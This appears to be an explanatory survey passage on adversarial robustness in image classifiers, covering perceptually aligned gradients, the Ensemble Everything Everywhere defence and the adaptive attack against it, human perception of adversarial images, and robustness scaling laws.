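Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect is peculiar to adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier $f$ more robust by averaging its class probabilities over noisy copies of the image:

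$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta)\big]$$

The underlying ImageNet network was trained on noisy images, never on attacked ones, but its smoothed version still had perceptually aligned gradients. The attack tended to produce one coherent object at a noise level of σ = 1, but scattered features of the target class across the image at σ = 0.25.

These pictures come from attacks with a Euclidean budget of 40. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a perturbation of that length could change every value by about 26 levels out of 255. An attack limited to changing each value by 8/255 can reach a length of only about 12.2. The pictures therefore show which way the gradients point, but not what an attack looks like within an ordinary budget.

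### Why robust training aligns the gradients

Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect by comparing how sensitive a classifier is to changes along the data manifold and to changes that lead away from it. For a small random change $u$ to the image, the classifier's score $f$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, the average squared change in the score is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. As the noise shrinks, this gives

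$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 away from it, the ratio is 1/10. A low ratio on the left means that off-manifold noise has little effect on the classifier, while on the right it means that the gradient lies mostly along the manifold, so a small step along the gradient leads towards other natural-looking images.

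Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it lowers this ratio because the training objective also rewards correct labels on clean images. A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell trucks from airplanes. Clean images do not differ in off-manifold directions, so training can remove sensitivity there without reducing accuracy on those images.

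Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. They applied three kinds of robust training at increasing strength and estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, where the networks were still accurate but were insensitive to most off-manifold noise.

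"Natural" here means similar to the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. Srinivas and colleagues measured the similarity with another neural network, not with human viewers. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training must lower the ratio.

Even if the account is right, it doesn't establish how robust such a classifier is, because the ratio depends on the gradient's direction and not its length. Two classifiers can have the same low ratio even if one changes its label after a tenth of the distance the other needs. Stutz and colleagues' attacks along the manifold exploit the sensitivity that remains.

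### Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust

Robust training produces aligned gradients, but the reverse is disputed. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. Their objective is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_{t}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

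where $f_t$ is the score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a reference direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly along the reference direction.

The simplest reference direction points from the image towards one fixed photograph of the target class. The best one came from a diffusion model. If the target class is airplane, for example, it is the direction that would make the image a more typical airplane minus the direction that would make it a more typical image of any kind. The table gives results for a small network on CIFAR-10, attacked with AutoAttack.

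| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean 0.5 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned with one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training at Euclidean 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

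Aligning the gradients made the networks more robust. A higher λ increased robustness and made the changes more recognisable, and adding the alignment term to an existing form of adversarial training raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%.

The second row of the table complicates the interpretation, because a direction towards one arbitrary airplane photograph provided most of the robustness to Euclidean attacks. A person would be unlikely to choose that direction to make a truck look like an airplane. It changes very smoothly from one image to the next, so part of the gain may come from training for smooth gradients. The experiment also covers only networks trained with this objective, so it cannot show that every network with aligned gradients is robust.

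### A defence with recognisable attacks

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which states that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. The paper's defence became the main test case for this claim.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence relies on the same conflict between layers that some detectors look for. They found that when an attack makes a network label a dog "car", the intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog, so they attached a simple classifier to each of many hidden layers and combined the predictions. The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of colour and contrast.

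Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker succeed by pushing one layer to an extreme, so the defence combines them with a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across the layers. The class's final score is the third-highest of the values left for that class. Here is an invented example with four layers and two classes.

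| Layer | Truck | Airplane | Truck, after subtraction | Airplane, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The average would be 3 for "truck" and 6.25 for "airplane", so layer D alone would decide the label. CrossMax uses the third-highest values, which are 0 for "truck" and −2 for "airplane", so it chooses "truck".

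Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Attacks on their network produced recognisable images of the target classes. This seemed to rule out gradient masking, since an attack would need useful gradients to produce such images.

#### The adaptive attack

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in this defense. The random changes to the input made the loss very jagged. CrossMax made the gradients worse, probably because the final scores depend on only a few of the layers' scores, and a tiny change to the image can switch which ones they are. When Zhang and colleagues modified the classifier so that every image had a known adversarial example nearby, the original evaluation's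 attack found only 60% of them.

For their own attack, they optimised the image against a copy of the network that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, then tested it on the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input. The table gives the accuracy that remained at 8/255 after they added each step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
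| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also a longer search and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Some of the perturbations were interpretable, such as one that changed a cat to a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

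Another reason recognisable attacks are weak evidence of robustness is that how recognisable they look can depend on the attacker's search method as well as on the network. In the original paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on ordinary pre-trained classifiers also look interpretable if the attacker builds the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions.

#### The error and the reply

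In the first version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues reported that the defence's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fort (2025) found a bug in the attack, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the perturbation could grow by another 8 levels each time, up to 160/255. In Fort's replication, it reached about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 30.5 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and all the figures above come from their corrected version, which uses a separate script to check the saved images.

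Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which combines all 54 layers he had described for the network, and measured a "preliminary" robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues had trained their models with the public code because the stronger models were not available. The two results are compatible. In the corrected evaluation, 14 of 100 test images were still classified correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 22%. Even if the stronger version does retain 20%, that is less than half of the 48% first reported.

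Fort also claims that successful attacks often change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images and a short list of classes. The attacks had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the new answers. Qin would call such attacks deflected rather than successful.

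Two images can show that such cases exist at 8/255, but not how common they are. Fort chose the images himself, and viewers agree more easily when they pick from a short list than when they answer freely. His note reports neither a vote count nor a comparison with the clean photographs. The opposing evidence is also informal, since Zhang and colleagues looked at a small selection of images and magnified perturbations without asking independent viewers to label them.

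The adaptive attack fooled the CIFAR-10 defence on about 51 more of the 100 images than AutoAttack did. The original claim could hold only if people saw the wrong class in nearly all of those 51 images, and nobody has shown anything close to this. The defence is therefore good evidence that a network can have recognisable, aligned gradients and still be easy to attack. Ganz and colleagues' result holds for one way of training networks, but the general hypothesis does not hold.

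### A bias in people's choices

A perturbation can influence people without changing what they would call the image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed an experiment to detect even a slight influence. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding to each a layer that blurs the image towards its edges as the human eye does. In most conditions, the perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 32 levels out of 255, which is large enough for people to notice.

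The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. They then had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

In one condition, with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, neither choice was right. For example, a participant might see an airplane the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. If the perturbation had no effect, people would choose the attacker's class half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes tested.

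This is a bias, and it can exist without anyone seeing a dog. Suppose people who would otherwise guess at random chose "dog" 55% of the time. A large enough experiment would detect the effect, although everyone might still describe the picture as an airplane if asked.

In the other conditions, one of the two choices was right. People made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones. To check whether the perturbation was just making the picture harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also turned it upside down before adding it to the image. Most participants were less accurate when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. So the specific pattern mattered, but many participants showed no effect or the opposite one.

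The images generally kept their original class when viewing time was unlimited. Elsayed and colleagues judged this mostly by inspection, but they also surveyed 13 participants by email about one spider that people often took for a snake. They conclude that they had fooled people who were short of time, without turning one animal into another.

### A change of label

Attacks on robust networks have a much larger effect on what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online and showed them ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds, with no interrupting pattern afterwards. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, so random guessing would pick the target category about 11% of the time.

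The researchers used PGD to generate perturbations against either an ordinary network or one adversarially trained at a Euclidean budget of 3. At a budget of 30, perturbations generated against the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those designed to make the robust network give any wrong answer led people to reject the original category about 90% of the time. Those designed to make it choose a particular category led people to choose that category 60% of the time. Blending the photograph with a real image of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

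In these results, people changed their labels rather than showing only a slight bias. The disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it. The perturbations weren't unusually large compared with those in the earlier experiment, since a length of 30 is equivalent to moving every value by about 20 levels, and Elsayed and colleagues used limits of 32 and 40. The main difference is probably the network used to compute the perturbations.

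The 60% is somewhat hard to interpret because participants had to choose from nine options, and could not say that they saw nothing recognisable or a dog with some features of a crab. When the attack started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were not convincing. The 90% also includes images that no longer looked like anything in particular.

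The size of the budget matters more for the argument about undetected attacks. A Euclidean length of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the network, and about two and a half times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 limit allows on images of this size. Gaziv and colleagues calculated that people began to choose the attacker's target more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, so they still rarely chose it at the training budget of 3. Perturbations found using robust networks do change what people see, but most of the effect appears well beyond the budgets at which researchers usually measure robustness.

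People were also less sensitive than the networks, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as often as a second robust network of the same kind. Perturbations between those two sizes can fool the network while people still see the original object.

### Attacks on a record-setting classifier

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closest to testing the argument at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, a record at the time, and then labelled the images on which the attack succeeded.

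Their first question was how far larger models and more data could take adversarial training. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic images and fitted formulas for the loss under attack. One of them is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. For the record model, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, the fitted values make the three terms about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. A larger model or more images can shrink only the first two. If the synthetic images were perfect, $E$ would be 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. No amount of computing would raise it further.

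This limit is a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as they used for their largest model. A different training method could also follow a different curve.

The research team suspected that part of the limit comes from attacked images that no longer show their original class. Under AutoAttack, the classifier mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, 28% of those the classifier mislabelled and 7.3% of the test set.

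The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. This is very close to the limit predicted by the formula, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The human figure depends on images made to fool one particular network, and attacking a more robust network would produce different images. It also includes mistakes that the attack did not cause, because the three people mislabelled some of the clean versions too.

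Three team members are a very small and unusual sample. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that the images had been attacked, which could have made them better at finding the original object or more willing to expect a wrong one. A larger group could easily give different percentages. Still, the study examined every successful attack on the classifier, so nobody could pick only the striking ones.

In 72% of the 2,629 images, enough labellers still recognised the original class for the image to count as valid, although the classifier was wrong. The rest were invalid, but not all of them showed the class that the classifier chose. Bartoldson and colleagues call an image deceptive if the classifier and most labellers gave it the same wrong label, and ambiguous if it shows no clear object. Deceptive images are the closest match to attacks that changed the class. They made up 39% of the invalid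 images (about 284), but only about 11% of all the images.

Even against an unusually robust classifier, most successful attacks at 8/255 did not turn the image into something else. The classifier had no detector. A good detector might reject more of the valid images than of the deceptive ones, but nobody has measured this for a classifier of similar strength.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This correction probably overstates the classifier's robustness. AutoAttack searches for any perturbation that fools the classifier, whether or not the original object stays recognisable. For many of the 727 images, another perturbation within the same budget may also fool the classifier but leave the object clear to a person, and an attacker who wanted the image to look unchanged would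 search for that one.
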